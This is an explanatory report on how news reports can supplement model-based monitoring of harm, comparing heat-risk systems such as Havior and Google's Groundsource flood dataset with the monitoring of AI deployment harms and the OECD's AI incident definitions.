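# News reports as early warning of harm from deployed AI, and what heat-risk monitoring shows about coverage gaps

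## What do heat models and AI benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Heat-risk monitoring tracks dangerously hot weather and the damage it does to people, buildings and services. Researchers rely mostly on numerical models, which estimate temperature and humidity by place and hour. Such a model can show that a city reached 40 °C on a given afternoon, but not who died there or which hospital lost power. *Save It for the "Hot" Day* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes Havior, a system that adds news reports to temperature models for this reason. An environmental scientist who helped design Havior said that the numerical model can't show how many people die because it calculates only meteorological variables.

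AI testing has a similar gap. Developers usually test an AI model before release on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The score measures how the model did on those prompts and leaves out what happened to the people who later used it for medical advice, homework or companionship.

Journalists do write about deaths, blackouts and lawsuits, so news reports might fill both gaps. To judge how well they do, we need a few terms, mostly from disaster research.

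### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and impact

Disaster researchers break risk into parts, and PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, gives standard definitions of the main ones. A *hazard* is the dangerous condition itself, such as several days of extreme heat, whether or not it hurts anyone. *Exposure* is the people, buildings and activities that the hazard can reach. *Vulnerability* is whatever makes them more likely to be harmed if it reaches them, such as age, illness or a badly built flat. *Impact* is the effect the hazard actually had.

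In the heatwave that hit France between 17 June and 2 July 2026, the hazard was the heat. According to *Canicule et santé* (2026), a bulletin from the national public health agency, Santé publique France, 24 and 25 June were the country's hottest days on record, and the national average over 24 hours reached 30 °C for the first time. Exposure was close to total, since the heatwave covered districts that hold 98.5% of the mainland population. The date also mattered because in June children are still in school and sitting exams, and most adults are at work, so people experience the same temperature in different places than they would in August.

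Santé publique France's *Canicules* (2026), a guide to the French alert system, lists old people first among those vulnerable to heat. It also includes young children, pregnant women, the chronically ill, and people who are isolated or homeless. The agency's preliminary estimate of the impact was at least 5,764 more deaths than normal, an increase of 36.2%. People aged 75 and over made up about two thirds of these deaths. But the steepest relative increase, 55.4%, was among people aged 45 to 64, which is hard to guess from a temperature map or a list of vulnerable groups.

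Nobody counted those 5,764 deaths one by one. Doctors rarely record heat as the primary cause on a death certificate, as Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, explains, because heat often kills by worsening an illness that the person already had. The civil records that the French agency uses carry no medical cause at all. So the agency took the total number of deaths on the heatwave days, 21,674, and subtracted the 15,910 that a statistical model led it to expect from six earlier years of data. (Even the 21,674 is partly an extrapolation, from about 5,000 municipalities that account for 84% of deaths.)

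Other methods give different death tolls. The same agency had earlier estimated 2,025 excess deaths by comparing the week of 22 to 28 June with the week before, and Xinhua's *June heatwave causes 2,025 excess all-cause deaths in France* (2026) notes that this figure came from electronic certificates covering about 60% of deaths. Climate scientists cited by Keating estimated more than 2,700 deaths over 17 days in June. These figures cover different dates, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a heatwave's death toll is an estimate that depends on choices such as method and dates, which makes it an uncertain standard for checking news reports.

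One kind of impact can also be a poor guide to another, so monitoring only one can understate the harm. During the French heatwaves of 2025, the heat illnesses that the agency tracks made up 0.8% of emergency-room visits, while heat accounted for an estimated 12.4% of deaths.

### Where it was hot, and for whom that was unusual

Researchers often use *reanalysis*, a gridded reconstruction of past weather, to find out where and when the hazard occurred. Observations from thermometers, ships and satellites have always had gaps. The *Fact sheet* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) explains that scientists rerun short-range forecasts for past dates on a modern weather model and blend in the observations made at the time. They then use the blended result as the starting point for the next forecast. Reanalysis covers the whole globe, so it is nicknamed "maps without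 gaps". ECMWF's current version, ERA5, goes back to 1940.

ERA5's estimates are less certain where observations are sparse. Its grid is also coarse. Li and colleagues put each cell at about 27.75 km on a side, so each hourly temperature is an average over about 770 square kilometres, which can hide how hot a treeless neighbourhood gets.

Temperature alone doesn't determine how dangerous a day is, because people and cities adapt to their usual weather. Researchers therefore also look at the local *percentile*, the share of days in that place that were cooler. The scientist who worked on Havior gave the example of 28 °C, which is dangerously hot for Beijing (98.6th percentile) but ordinary for a summer's day in Hong Kong (75.4th). If the percentiles cover the whole year, Beijing has about five days warmer than that and Hong Kong about ninety.

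*Relation between Temperature and Mortality in Thirteen Spanish Cities* reports that the temperature at which the fewest people die ranges from about 14 °C in Vigo, on the Atlantic coast, to 23 °C in Seville. Because the danger of a given temperature varies by place, the French alert system uses local thresholds. It averages the daily minimum and maximum temperatures separately over three days and compares each average with a threshold near the district's 99.5th percentile, so the thresholds are higher in Marseille than in Rennes.

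Temperature models can also be used to estimate deaths. Epidemiologists fit a curve to past data relating each day's temperature to the number of deaths, then apply it to the temperatures of a new summer. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues) did this for 854 European cities and estimated 50,391 heat deaths between June and August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 46,026 to 53,878. For the overall burden of heat, this is probably better than anything a newspaper could offer. But the estimate is only the number of deaths one would expect at those temperatures, based on past summers. It contains no record of any person, and it would not show whether a power cut had turned off the air conditioning in one district.

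The number of deaths attributed to heat also depends on the baseline. *Heat Exposure Definitions in Temperature–Mortality Studies* (Tobías, Hashizume and Madaniyazi, 2026) compares two baselines for Spain in the summer of 2022. Deaths were lowest at 20 °C, and days above 26.6 °C counted as extreme. The extreme days account for 11,662 deaths when measured against the risk at 20 °C, but 3,220 when measured against the risk at 26.6 °C. Both calculations use the same days, population and curve. The larger number is the full burden of those days, and the smaller one is the most deaths that protective measures could prevent if they started at 26.6 °C.

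### What a benchmark score leaves out

An AI benchmark is roughly analogous to a temperature model. In heat researchers' terms, the hazard in AI is a system's tendency to fail in harmful ways, and a benchmark is an attempt to measure that tendency without waiting for anyone to get hurt. Exposure is the amount and kind of use. Vulnerability depends on who the users are and what state they are in, and impact is what happens to them or to others as a result.

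Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice on 1 in 10,000 test prompts, and people send it ten million medical questions a day. If the real questions resembled the test prompts, the chatbot would give 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The test score doesn't measure how many people would follow that advice, or how many of those would be fine anyway.

AI benchmarks are less complete than heat reanalysis. Reanalysis reconstructs actual conditions for every square of the map and every hour since 1940. A benchmark covers only the prompts its makers thought to write, under conditions they set up. Real users may talk to a model for months or use it for purposes no tester imagined, and researchers have to guess from test results how the model behaves in those cases. Anyone who wants to combine model tests with news therefore starts with weaker data on AI than on heat.

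Harm that arises when an AI system is in real use, as opposed to a failure that appears only in a test, is *deployment harm*. The closest thing to an official vocabulary for it comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out its definitions. An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm of one of these kinds:

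- injury or harm to people's health, which includes their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

This definition of an AI incident includes deliberate misuse. It also includes harm from before a system's release, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training on someone else's material, so not every AI incident is a deployment harm.

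The OECD defines an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, which includes near misses. For example, a self-driving car running a red light is an AI hazard if it hits nobody and an AI incident if it hits a pedestrian.

The word "hazard" thus has two senses. For a heat researcher, the French heatwave was a hazard both before anyone died and after thousands had, whereas the OECD's scheme classifies an event that has done actual harm as an incident. Writing "OECD AI hazard" each time is the safest way to avoid confusing the two.

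### Precision and recall

Any system that detects harmful events, from news or other sources, can flag events that didn't happen or miss events that did. *Precision* is the share of flagged events that are real, and *recall* is the share of real events that the system flags.

If a country has 50 heatwaves in a decade and a program that reads the news flags 40 heatwaves, 30 of them real, the program's precision is 75% (30 of 40) and its recall is 60% (30 of 50). Raising one usually lowers the other. If the program flagged only the ten best-documented cases, and all ten were real, its precision would rise to 100% but its recall would fall to 20%. The designers of the French alert system faced a similar trade-off in 2004, when they tested several temperature indicators against 30 years of deaths in 14 cities. They chose the one with the best compromise between sensitivity (another name for recall)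 and specificity (the share of harmless days that set off no alarm).

Precision is fairly easy to check, because someone can look at the 40 flagged events and see which are real. Recall is much harder to check, because that takes an independent list of everything that happened, including events missing from the news. Temperature data can supply such a list for heat hazards, though not for heat deaths, but nobody has a comparable list for AI harms.

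A recall of 60% also doesn't show which events are missing. If the 20 missed heatwaves were spread randomly across the country, the reported ones would still be a representative sample. But if they all struck poor rural districts, the news would underrepresent those districts, and more articles from the capital wouldn't fix that. A *coverage gap* is a place, group or kind of harm that reports systematically leave out.

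### What "early warning" can mean

A weather forecast can warn people before the first harm. Because reporters need something to report, news can usually do no more than warn people after the first harms and before many more.

Santé publique France's *Heat Waves and Health in France* (2026) dates the French heatwave's orange alert to 18 June and its red alert to 21 June. Deaths and emergency visits for heat illness rose sharply from 22 June, and deaths peaked on 26 June. Even these forecast-based alerts gave little lead time, because hospital admissions for heat illness had started to climb on 18 June, the day of the orange alert. The agency published figures on deaths much later, on 28 June, and they covered 24 to 26 June, according to its *Update on all-cause mortality for the period from June 22 to 28* (2026). By then the worst was over, since 56% of the excess deaths occurred from 25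 to 27 June. The agency advised acting on forecasts without waiting to observe the impact.

That seems clearly right for a heatwave. It is less clear for AI, because no forecast of similar quality exists and a product may stay in use for years. A news story about the first few victims could in principle still come before most of the harm.

News reports can give early warning only if they cover the first few victims. In the peak week of the French heatwave, deaths at home rose by 91% and deaths in healthcare facilities by 19.7%, according to Xinhua, and a death at home may have no witness. Many countries still don't treat extreme heat as a disaster, and *GAR 2025 Hazards* (2025), from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), links this to significant underreporting. The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents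 and Hazards Monitor* says these are probably only a subset of the total. For both heat and AI, the questions are whether adding news to model-based monitoring reveals harm that would otherwise go unnoticed, and whose harm would still be missed.

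## How does a heat-risk system combine temperature models with news reports?

Havior is a computer program that shows temperature data and news articles about one city on the same screen so that an expert can compare them. Li and colleagues built it as a research prototype over a year of weekly meetings with two environmental scientists. A language model sorts the articles, but the program doesn't combine them with the temperatures into a single risk score, so the expert has to work out what the articles imply about the city's heat.

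### Temperatures and return periods

Havior takes its weather data from ERA5 for 2015 to 2023 and averages each day's 24 hourly temperatures. This daily mean is better than the daily maximum at representing people's exposure over the whole day, including a hot night.

The program then calculates how unusual each temperature is for the city, using the local percentile and the *return period*, which is the average time between events at least that hot. A temperature with a return period of 50 years has a 1 in 50 chance of being reached in any one year. If the years are independent, its chance of being reached at least once in a decade is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

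Return periods are useful for extreme heat because they separate days that percentiles lump together. Two days near the 99.9th percentile could have return periods of 5 and 50 years. But long return periods are hard to estimate from nine summers. A 50-year event probably didn't happen in that time, so the estimate has to extrapolate from milder days. A longer ERA5 record was available, but its cooler early decades would make today's heat look rarer than it is.

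For the days ahead, Havior uses Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, to forecast temperatures up to 14 days out.

### From temperature to deaths

Havior also includes a mortality curve for each city, from an earlier epidemiological study of 384 locations. The curve shows the *relative risk* of death at each temperature, which is the death rate at that temperature divided by the death rate at the *minimum mortality temperature*, where the fewest people die. Most curves are U-shaped because both cold and heat kill people. The curves exclude deaths from external causes, such as accidental drowning.

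Suppose 100 people a day die in a city at its minimum mortality temperature, and the relative risk at 31 °C is 1.2. We would then expect 120 deaths on a day at 31 °C and attribute 20 of them to heat. In general, the share of deaths due to heat is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk. Here that is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%.

The curve can't show how two heatwaves with the same temperatures differed. A single curve for a whole city also hides differences between neighbourhoods. *Effect Modification of the Association between Short-term Meteorological Factors and Mortality*, a study of Hong Kong, cites earlier work in Montreal, where the risk of death on hot days rose significantly more in the parts of the city with the hottest surfaces.

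### How Havior handles the news

Li and colleagues bought 7.7 million articles from Wisers, a news-data company. The articles cover environmental subjects in general, come from Chinese publishers, and mostly concern East Asia between July 2015 and June 2023. The researchers left out websites that mainly repost stories from official news agencies. This removes some repetition, though several newspapers can still report the same death.

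GPT-3.5, an outdated OpenAI language model, turned each article into a structured record. It copied some fields from the text, including the place, time, risk and consequences, and inferred others, such as topic tags and advice on what to do. An expert can check the copied fields against the article, but the advice comes partly from the model.

Even one city has far too many articles to read, so the expert narrows them down in steps:

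1. The expert types keywords or accepts ones that Havior generates from the temperature data. For example, four or more days at the 97.5th percentile produce the keyword "heatwave".
2. Havior drops articles whose records show that they concern another place or have nothing to do with heat risk. The expert can filter further by date, temperature or number of casualties.
3. A language model groups the tags into topics and gives each topic a title. The topics appear as hexagons, shaded by how many articles they contain.
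4. The expert opens a topic and reads its articles, or ranks them by how similar they are to a chosen sentence or article.
5. The expert can also ask a question in ordinary language. Havior finds relevant articles and passes them to the language model along with the question, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The answer links to the articles so that the expert can check it.

The topic map is probably the most important of these for finding neglected harms. Its topics come from the articles rather than from keywords chosen in advance, so it can include subjects that nobody thought to look for.

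### Where the two sides meet

Havior uses temperature data to help choose the keywords for retrieving news articles. It shows the number of articles as bars on the temperature timeline and plots the places they mention on the temperature map. A language model then drafts a report from the numerical results and any findings the expert has saved.

Havior links temperature models to news reports most closely on the mortality curve. For each temperature, it picks an article as an example of what can happen in such heat, so that a relative risk of 1.2 is paired with a real event. This may help a city official who has never seen a mortality curve. But Havior picks the article that reports the most deaths, which is not a typical one. The highest death toll in 500 articles will also usually be higher than the highest in five, so a common temperature can get a deadlier example than a rare one just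 because journalists wrote more about it.

News reports never change the curve that relates temperature to the risk of death. Even if a hundred articles report a power cut, the estimated risk at 31 °C stays the same. This keeps the biases of the news out of the risk estimates, but it also means that Havior can't show how much the news improves them.

### The 2022 heatwave in Hong Kong and Shanghai

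China broke more heat records in 2022 than in 2024, its hottest year overall, according to Carbon Brief. Six experts used Havior to look back at Hong Kong's heatwave in the summer of 2022, starting with 24 July. The mean temperature that day was close to the 100th percentile and had a long return period. It didn't look alarming at first because, at around 31 °C, it was only slightly above the normal range of 26 to 29 °C.

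Their search returned 2,246 articles. Most covered familiar subjects, such as a marathon in which many runners were hurt in the heat. But the experts also found three things they hadn't expected:

- In the summer of 2018, remote villages without mains water had run short, and the government had faced criticism for it.
- Insects had damaged crops in 2018, 2021 and 2022. The articles linked this to heat and drought, and to tropical butterflies that had migrated to Hong Kong.
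- High temperatures went along with more deaths among mental health patients. The article connected this to Hong Kong's lack of green space and open sky.

Shanghai was the second case study in the June 2024 version of the work, and Li and colleagues later used it to illustrate the topic map. A "power crisis" topic stood out there, which included articles on power shortages and emergency repairs.

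A temperature model couldn't have produced any of these findings, because it doesn't represent pipes, insects, patients or power stations. The power shortage seems the most useful finding for judging the danger to life, since a mortality curve may underestimate deaths when air conditioning fails.

The finding on mental health patients is different, because other data can reveal it. A reporter can't observe a correlation between temperature and deaths, so the article was presumably about someone's research. *Mental Health Disorders and Summer Temperature-Related Mortality* also found, using data on individual deaths, that people with mental disorders had a higher risk of dying in extreme heat than the rest of the population. In Hong Kong itself, *Health Disparity Resulting from the Effect of Built Environment on Temperature-Related Mortality* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) studied how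 green space and buildings affect deaths related to temperature. Here the news usefully pointed the experts to something epidemiologists could already measure, but it wasn't a new source of evidence about harm.

### Why did the water stories stop?

All the articles about tap water dated from the summer of 2018, so the experts inferred that the government had since dealt with the problem. One of them, the director of the city's observatory, had thought the shortage ended because rainfall returned to normal after a very dry year. Li and colleagues then found a government document and concluded that it proved the inference right and the director's earlier explanation wrong.

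The Water Supplies Department's *偏遠鄉村供水計劃* (2018) is limited evidence. It is a discussion paper asking a district council to support piped water for one village, Mui Tsz Lam, which took its water from a stream. Sha Tin District Council's *Notice of Meeting* (2018) lists the proposal for discussion on 1 November. The department hoped to start work in the second quarter of 2019 and finish in the last quarter of 2020, provided that the council agreed, the land issues were settled and the project received funding.

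Even on that schedule, the lack of articles in the summers of 2019 and 2020 can't be due to the pipes, but it could be due to rain, which would have refilled the stream. So the director may well have been right, at least about those two summers. It's also possible that villages ran short again and no newspaper covered it.

When news reports of a harm stop, the harm may have been fixed, conditions may have changed temporarily, or journalists may have turned to other stories. Finding out which requires evidence from outside the news. The same would be true if newspapers stopped reporting on people harmed by a particular chatbot.

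Government water officials also knew about the villages' vulnerable water supply before the 2018 articles alerted heat experts to it. The Hong Kong Legislative Council paper *重訂水務署助理署長職位* (2017) explains that mains water reached about 99.9% of the population and that the exceptions were mostly remote, thinly populated villages. These villages relied on streams or wells, and the government delivered water if those sources ran dry. Anyone who had combined a list of the villages with rainfall data could have identified the risk a year before the newspapers did.

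### How strong is the evidence for Havior?

The evaluation was small and not fully independent. The June 2024 version of the paper by Li and colleagues reports interviews with five experts. The version published in 2025 reports interviews with six, two of whom had helped design the system, and an experiment on how well the language model extracts information. Each expert had an hour of training and exploration, then half an hour for a survey and an interview.

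The average score was at least 6 out of 7 on all ten survey questions, and all six experts gave the top score to the statement that they would use Havior again. The lowest score for the weather panel, a 4, came from the professor with 33 years' experience who had helped create it, so the designers weren't simply flattering their own work. The observatory's director wanted several more days with the system before answering some questions. Nobody compared Havior with an ordinary search of a newspaper archive, so the scores can't show how much of the benefit came from Havior rather than from reading old news.

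Early warning, through alerts based on real-time data and historical trends, was the first of three design goals in the 2024 version. Li and colleagues didn't measure how well Havior met this goal. They could have run it on past dates with only the data available at the time, then counted correct warnings, false alarms and days of lead time. Instead, the experts looked back at a heatwave whose outcome they knew. Two of them noticed that the number of articles jumped in the summers of 2018 and 2022, and Li and colleagues took this to mean that someone using Havior in 2022 could have inferred that a severe heatwave was likely. But many of the 2022 articles must have been about the heatwave itself, so a forecaster wouldn't have had them beforehand.

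Processing time isn't the main obstacle to combining news with a 14-day forecast. Havior takes more than two weeks to prepare one city's articles, but those articles span eight years. That is roughly seven minutes for each day of news, and a live system would only have to add new articles.

Articles from earlier heatwaves could plausibly help with warnings in another way. The forecast would show when dangerous heat is coming, and the articles would show what to check, such as village water supplies or the power grid. This would work only for harms that resemble past ones. The experts broadly accepted that limit, though one thought even new extremes would bring risks similar to those already in the news.

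Havior's display may also steer experts towards the wrong harms. It draws a symbol for each article, which is larger when more people were killed, injured or otherwise affected. The researchers assumed that articles with more casualties matter more, and the two designers agreed. In the Hong Kong study, the experts first opened the article with the largest symbol, which was about the marathon, and then the one with the most deaths.

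News articles can miss a pensioner who dies alone in a hot flat, while runners who collapse in public are easy to count and report. The designers reduced this problem by giving articles without casualty figures a grey dot to keep them visible. The experts also found the water shortage through the topic map, which doesn't depend on casualties.

The language model also made mistakes, such as listing an "overheating" real estate market among the risks of hot weather. A newer model would probably avoid that mistake, and an expert would spot it immediately. An incorrect number of deaths is harder to spot. The director said he preferred exploring the articles himself to receiving an automatic report he might not fully trust.

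### What working heat warnings use

National weather and health agencies usually issue heat warnings by comparing a weather forecast with a threshold, as the French system does. They don't combine temperature models with news reports. The details of their methods vary a lot from country to country. *Untangling the fragmented landscape* (Pereira Marghidan et al., 2025) describes many competing heat indices, with incompatible definitions and thresholds that grew out of separate traditions in health, meteorology and climate science. Luxembourg's weather service, for example, has studied an index that combines temperature with radiation, wind and humidity, calculated from ERA5 on the same grid that Havior uses (MeteoLux, 2026).

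Some newer systems forecast deaths instead of just temperatures. *Forecast skill assessment of an operational continental heat-cold-health forecasting system* evaluates one that covers Europe. The system starts with an ensemble forecast, a set of weather forecasts that together show the range of likely outcomes. It corrects their known biases and converts the temperatures into expected daily deaths, using mortality curves that allow for a delay because a person may die several days after the worst heat. *Reliable forecasts of heat-health emergencies at least one week in advance* reports that systems of this kind can forecast such emergencies reliably at least a week ahead.

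That result is much stronger than anything Havior has shown about early warning, because it comes from testing the forecasts. But these systems predict how many people are likely to die, and would not show that a particular village was about to run out of water.

Data on deaths and illness often arrive too late to affect a warning. The UK Health Security Agency, for example, reports each year on heat deaths in England. According to its *Quality and methodology information heat mortality monitoring reports*, the agency compares the deaths that occurred with the number predicted from temperatures and deaths in previous summers. In a European Environment Agency survey, four respondents said that such systems were still under development in their countries, and only Finland gave a start date, 2026. *Assessment of Heat Action Plans* finds that few early warning systems include data on health outcomes.

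None of these systems is described as using news reports. The observatory's director and one of Havior's designers hoped to use Havior in the observatory's work, but that would depart from normal practice.

The European forecasts suggest a way to test whether news is worth adding. Researchers could give a forecasting model news records as well as weather data and see whether its predictions improve. The news would need to be in a form that a model can learn from, rather than articles for an expert to read. *CLLMate* (2024) takes a step in this direction by pairing ERA5 data with Wisers articles, so that models can learn to forecast the events that newspapers report.

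## How are news reports turned into data good enough to train a forecast?

A forecasting model needs to train on thousands of records in the same format, each giving what happened, where and when, so that a program can pair every record with the weather at that place and time. Turning articles into such records is called *news extraction*. Google has done this for floods on a very large scale and used the records to train a public flood forecast. Smaller studies of droughts and storms give a better idea of which details a language model extracts correctly.

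### From article to record

Most projects follow roughly the same steps, and each step introduces its own errors. Carvalho's tutorial for climate researchers, *Natural Language Processing for extracting structured information on climate impacts from text*, works through most of these steps using ten invented articles.

1. Collect articles, usually with a keyword search. *EventMapper* (2020) gives the example of "flood", which also turns up in writing about immigration, economics and the *Halo* video games. A keyword search also misses articles that never name the hazard, such as a report on ruined crops that doesn't mention the heat.
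2. Remove duplicates, because counting the same report twice inflates the statistics. Carvalho's program compares the words in each pair of articles and, if they are similar enough, keeps the later one. Two of the invented articles describe the same flood in Bangladesh, with 47 deaths in the first version and 52 in the update. (The tutorial's saved results still come from the first version, so it's easy to end up with an outdated death toll.)
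3. Screen for relevance. The keyword "drought" lets through an article about a drought in venture capital funding, much like the "overheating" property market that misled Havior. Warnings are harder to screen out, because an article about a flood expected tomorrow can read much like one about a flood that happened.
4. Extract the details into a fixed *schema*, a form with the same fields for every article, such as hazard, date, place and deaths. One of Carvalho's headlines is about a typhoon that triggered floods and landslides. Mistral 7B, a small open model, recorded the typhoon and the floods but not the landslides.
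5. Resolve dates and places. A program has to turn "last Tuesday" into a date by counting back from the day of publication, and a place name into an area on a map. An easy mistake is to record the publication date as the date of the disaster.
6. Merge records of the same event. If the program merges too little, one flood appears several times. If it merges too much, separate floods in neighbouring towns become one.
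7. Check a sample by hand. Carvalho recommends that at least two people label the same articles independently, because they may disagree about things like whether a temporary evacuation counts as displacement. If they disagree often, the definitions need work before anyone can judge the model.

Articles found by keyword search need screening because many don't mention a real event. *Flood Event Extraction from News Media to Support Satellite-Based Flood Insurance* (2023) describes 39,777 articles about Bangladesh that matched a search for flood-related words. Two flood experts read 1,380 of them and found that only 400, or 29%, mentioned a real flood. If those articles were typical, about 70% of what a keyword search finds would have to be discarded. The OECD's AI incident monitor is subject to similar errors.

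### Which details can a language model extract reliably?

*CienaLLM* (Vela-Tambo, Gracia and Dominguez-Castro, 2025) tests 12 open language models on Spanish newspaper articles about drought. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), so the score is low if either one is low.

The best setup used Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from September 2024. Its results varied a lot by task:

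| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an article is about a drought | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Identify harm to crops, livestock, water or energy, in drought articles only | 0.837 | 0.911 | 0.873 |
| The same, with unrelated articles mixed in | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.782 |
| List the provinces affected | 0.734 | 0.340 | 0.465 |

The model was very good at recognising drought articles, fairly good at identifying what the drought had damaged, and poor at identifying where, missing about two thirds of the affected provinces. Journalists often mention a river, a reservoir or "the northeast of the peninsula" and leave readers to work out the provinces. The median article concerned one province, but a few covered all 50, which may also have lowered recall.

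This is a serious problem for training a forecast, because a record with the wrong location gets paired with the wrong weather.

Some of the disagreement between the model and the expert labels arises because experts disagree about the right label, and a better model can't remove that ambiguity. When a second expert relabelled one set of articles by type of impact, the two experts' agreement was 0.695 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

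Model size mattered more than prompting technique. The smallest Qwen model had an F1 of 0.646 on types of damage and 0.007 on provinces. Asking a model to criticise and correct its own answer gave no measurable gain. An older kind of classifier, which other researchers had trained on labelled drought articles, scored almost as well as the best language model (0.769 against 0.782 on the mixed articles) and took about 1.5 seconds per article instead of 30. At 30 seconds each, five million articles would take almost five years to process one after another, so Vela-Tambo and colleagues suggest using a fast filter first and a language model only on what remains.

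Li, Zahra and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Build a Database of Climate Extreme Impacts*, compared three models on 170 storms, floods and other events. They scored each field from 0 (correct) to 1 (completely wrong). For a number such as a death toll, the error is the difference between the true and extracted values divided by their sum. If 10 people died, an answer of 11 gives an error of 1/21, or about 0.05, and an answer of 100 gives 90/110, or about 0.82. For countries, the true and extracted lists are combined, and the error is the share of countries in the combined list that appear in only one of the two.

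| Field | GPT-4 | Mixtral | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| Countries affected | 0.295 | 0.446 | 0.452 |
| Month it began | 0.043 | 0.150 | 0.753 |
| Deaths (minimum) | 0.046 | 0.188 | 0.199 |
| Economic damage (minimum) | 0.151 | 0.454 | 0.611 |

Place was again a weak field, even though the models only had to name countries. Some of the errors came from island groups that cover several countries. Mistral's score on dates was very low, mostly because it often produced badly formatted files that the next program couldn't read.

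The "GPT-4" column comes partly from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which the researchers used for shorter articles and for all the dates. They used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for long articles.

These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy, because 158 of the 170 events came from Wikipedia, where a box at the top of the page often gives the total damage. The other 12 came from Artemis, a news service for the insurance industry. On those 12, GPT-4's error for damage rose from about 0.10 to 0.83, mainly because it confused insured losses with total losses. Twelve events is a tiny sample, but Artemis is closer to ordinary news than Wikipedia.

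In *Wikimpacts 1.0*, Li, Thiery and colleagues later used GPT-4o to build a full database from Wikipedia. Its error was 0.03 for deaths and 0.05 for timing, but between 0.21 and 0.29 for injuries, homelessness, displacement and damaged buildings. Dates and deaths therefore seem fairly safe to extract, at least from tidy text, while the other impacts seem less so.

However, a number copied correctly from its source can still be wrong. Li, Thiery and colleagues matched 179 events with EM-DAT, a widely used disaster database, and the two sources gave the same death toll for only 32 of them.

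All the models in these studies are outdated. The newest one Vela-Tambo and colleagues tested came out in March 2025, and they noticed that newer models made fewer formatting errors. A current model would probably do better on every field, but it still couldn't identify which provinces a journalist meant if the article doesn't make that clear.

### Groundsource: 2.6 million flood records

Flash floods are a good subject for news extraction because other records of them are poor. Google's older flood forecasts are for rivers and are trained on data from water gauges, but a flash flood can fill a street far from any gauge. Satellites miss many floods because of clouds or because they pass over too late. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), run by the United Nations and the European Commission, has only about 10,000 entries and concentrates on high-impact disasters.

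*Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google used news to build a much larger list, going back to 2000. HyperAI's *How Google’s Gemini Extracted 2.6 Million Flood Events from 150 Countries’ News* explains how Google narrowed down the articles. Google started with about 9.5 million web pages that its software had rated as relevant to floods, of which 7.5 million were usable. Gemini, Google's language model, classified about 5 million of these as reporting a real flood. On a sample that people had labelled, the model's precision at this step was about 75% and its recall about 90%.

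Google translated the articles from 80 languages into English, then instructed Gemini to separate actual floods from warnings, policy meetings and general discussions of risk. Gemini then worked out the dates and identified the places, down to neighbourhoods and streets, and Google's mapping software converted the places into areas on a map.

Finally, Google merged records that overlapped in space and time. According to *google groundsource explorer*, a guide to the dataset, Google also removed any record that covered more than 5,000 square kilometres, stretched more than 500 km or lasted longer than seven days. That left 2.6 million records from more than 150 countries, with an average area of 142 square kilometres.

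Google calls these 2.6 million records flood events, but there must be fewer separate floods, because one large flood can produce a record for each town or neighbourhood it reached.

To measure precision, people checked 400 randomly chosen records. Of these, 60% had both the place and the time right, and 82% were accurate enough to be useful, for example because they gave the correct district or were within a day of the flood's reported peak. If the sample is representative, more than 450,000 records in the full dataset are unusable. *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods* (alphasignalai) reports that the errors included cities placed in the wrong country and dates that Gemini had made up from vague reports. *Groundsource*, a conference abstract by the same team (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), gives different figures of about 800,000 events and 75%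 precision, which may describe an earlier version.

82% is probably good enough for training a forecast. A model that learns from millions of examples can tolerate many wrong ones if the errors are scattered, because they don't form a consistent pattern with the weather. It is much worse for someone who wants to know whether a particular street flooded in 2014, because there is nearly a one in five chance that the record is useless.

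Groundsource had high recall for severe floods, capturing between 85% and 100% of those that GDACS recorded between 2020 and 2026. But severe floods are also the ones journalists are most likely to cover. Google has no similar list of small floods to check against, and it built Groundsource because no such list existed.

The number of records in the dataset also rises with the growth of online news. *Dissecting Groundsource* (rdjarbeng, 2026), an independent inspection of the data, found 40,581 records for 2000 to 2009 combined and 402,012 for 2024 alone, about a hundred times as many per year. Floods haven't become a hundred times more common, so the raw counts can't show how flooding has changed. Africa has about 17% of the world's people but accounts for 4.2% of the records.

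Each Groundsource record contains only an area, its size, the dates and an identification number. It doesn't link to the original article, so users can't check a suspicious record. Li, Zahra and colleagues, by contrast, stored the passage behind each piece of information. Groundsource also leaves out deaths and damage, so it shows where a hazard occurred but not what impact it had.

### A forecast that learned from old news

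Google used these records to train a model that predicts whether a flash flood is likely in an area in the next 24 hours, given the weather and local conditions (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026, *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*).

The model uses three kinds of information:

- the weather over the previous seven days
- the weather forecast for the next day, from ECMWF and from an AI weather model by Google DeepMind
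- fixed features of the area, such as how built-up it is, how the land slopes and how fast the soil absorbs water

The past weather data comes from global rainfall and weather products, because many poorer countries lack the local radar that national warning systems depend on. The model outputs the probability of a flood in the region the next day, according to slides in CIROH's *DL for Flood Forecasting* (2026).

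The model's central component is a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), a type of neural network for data that arrive in sequence. It processes the weather one time step at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. The summary is useful because a storm that would be harmless after a dry week can cause a flood after a wet one. During training, the network adjusts how much of each step to keep in the summary until its predictions fit the recorded floods as well as possible.

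Google needed the articles to train the model, but the daily forecast uses only weather data. The model can therefore warn of a flood before anyone has reported it, or in a town that no newspaper has ever covered, as long as future floods follow similar weather to past ones.

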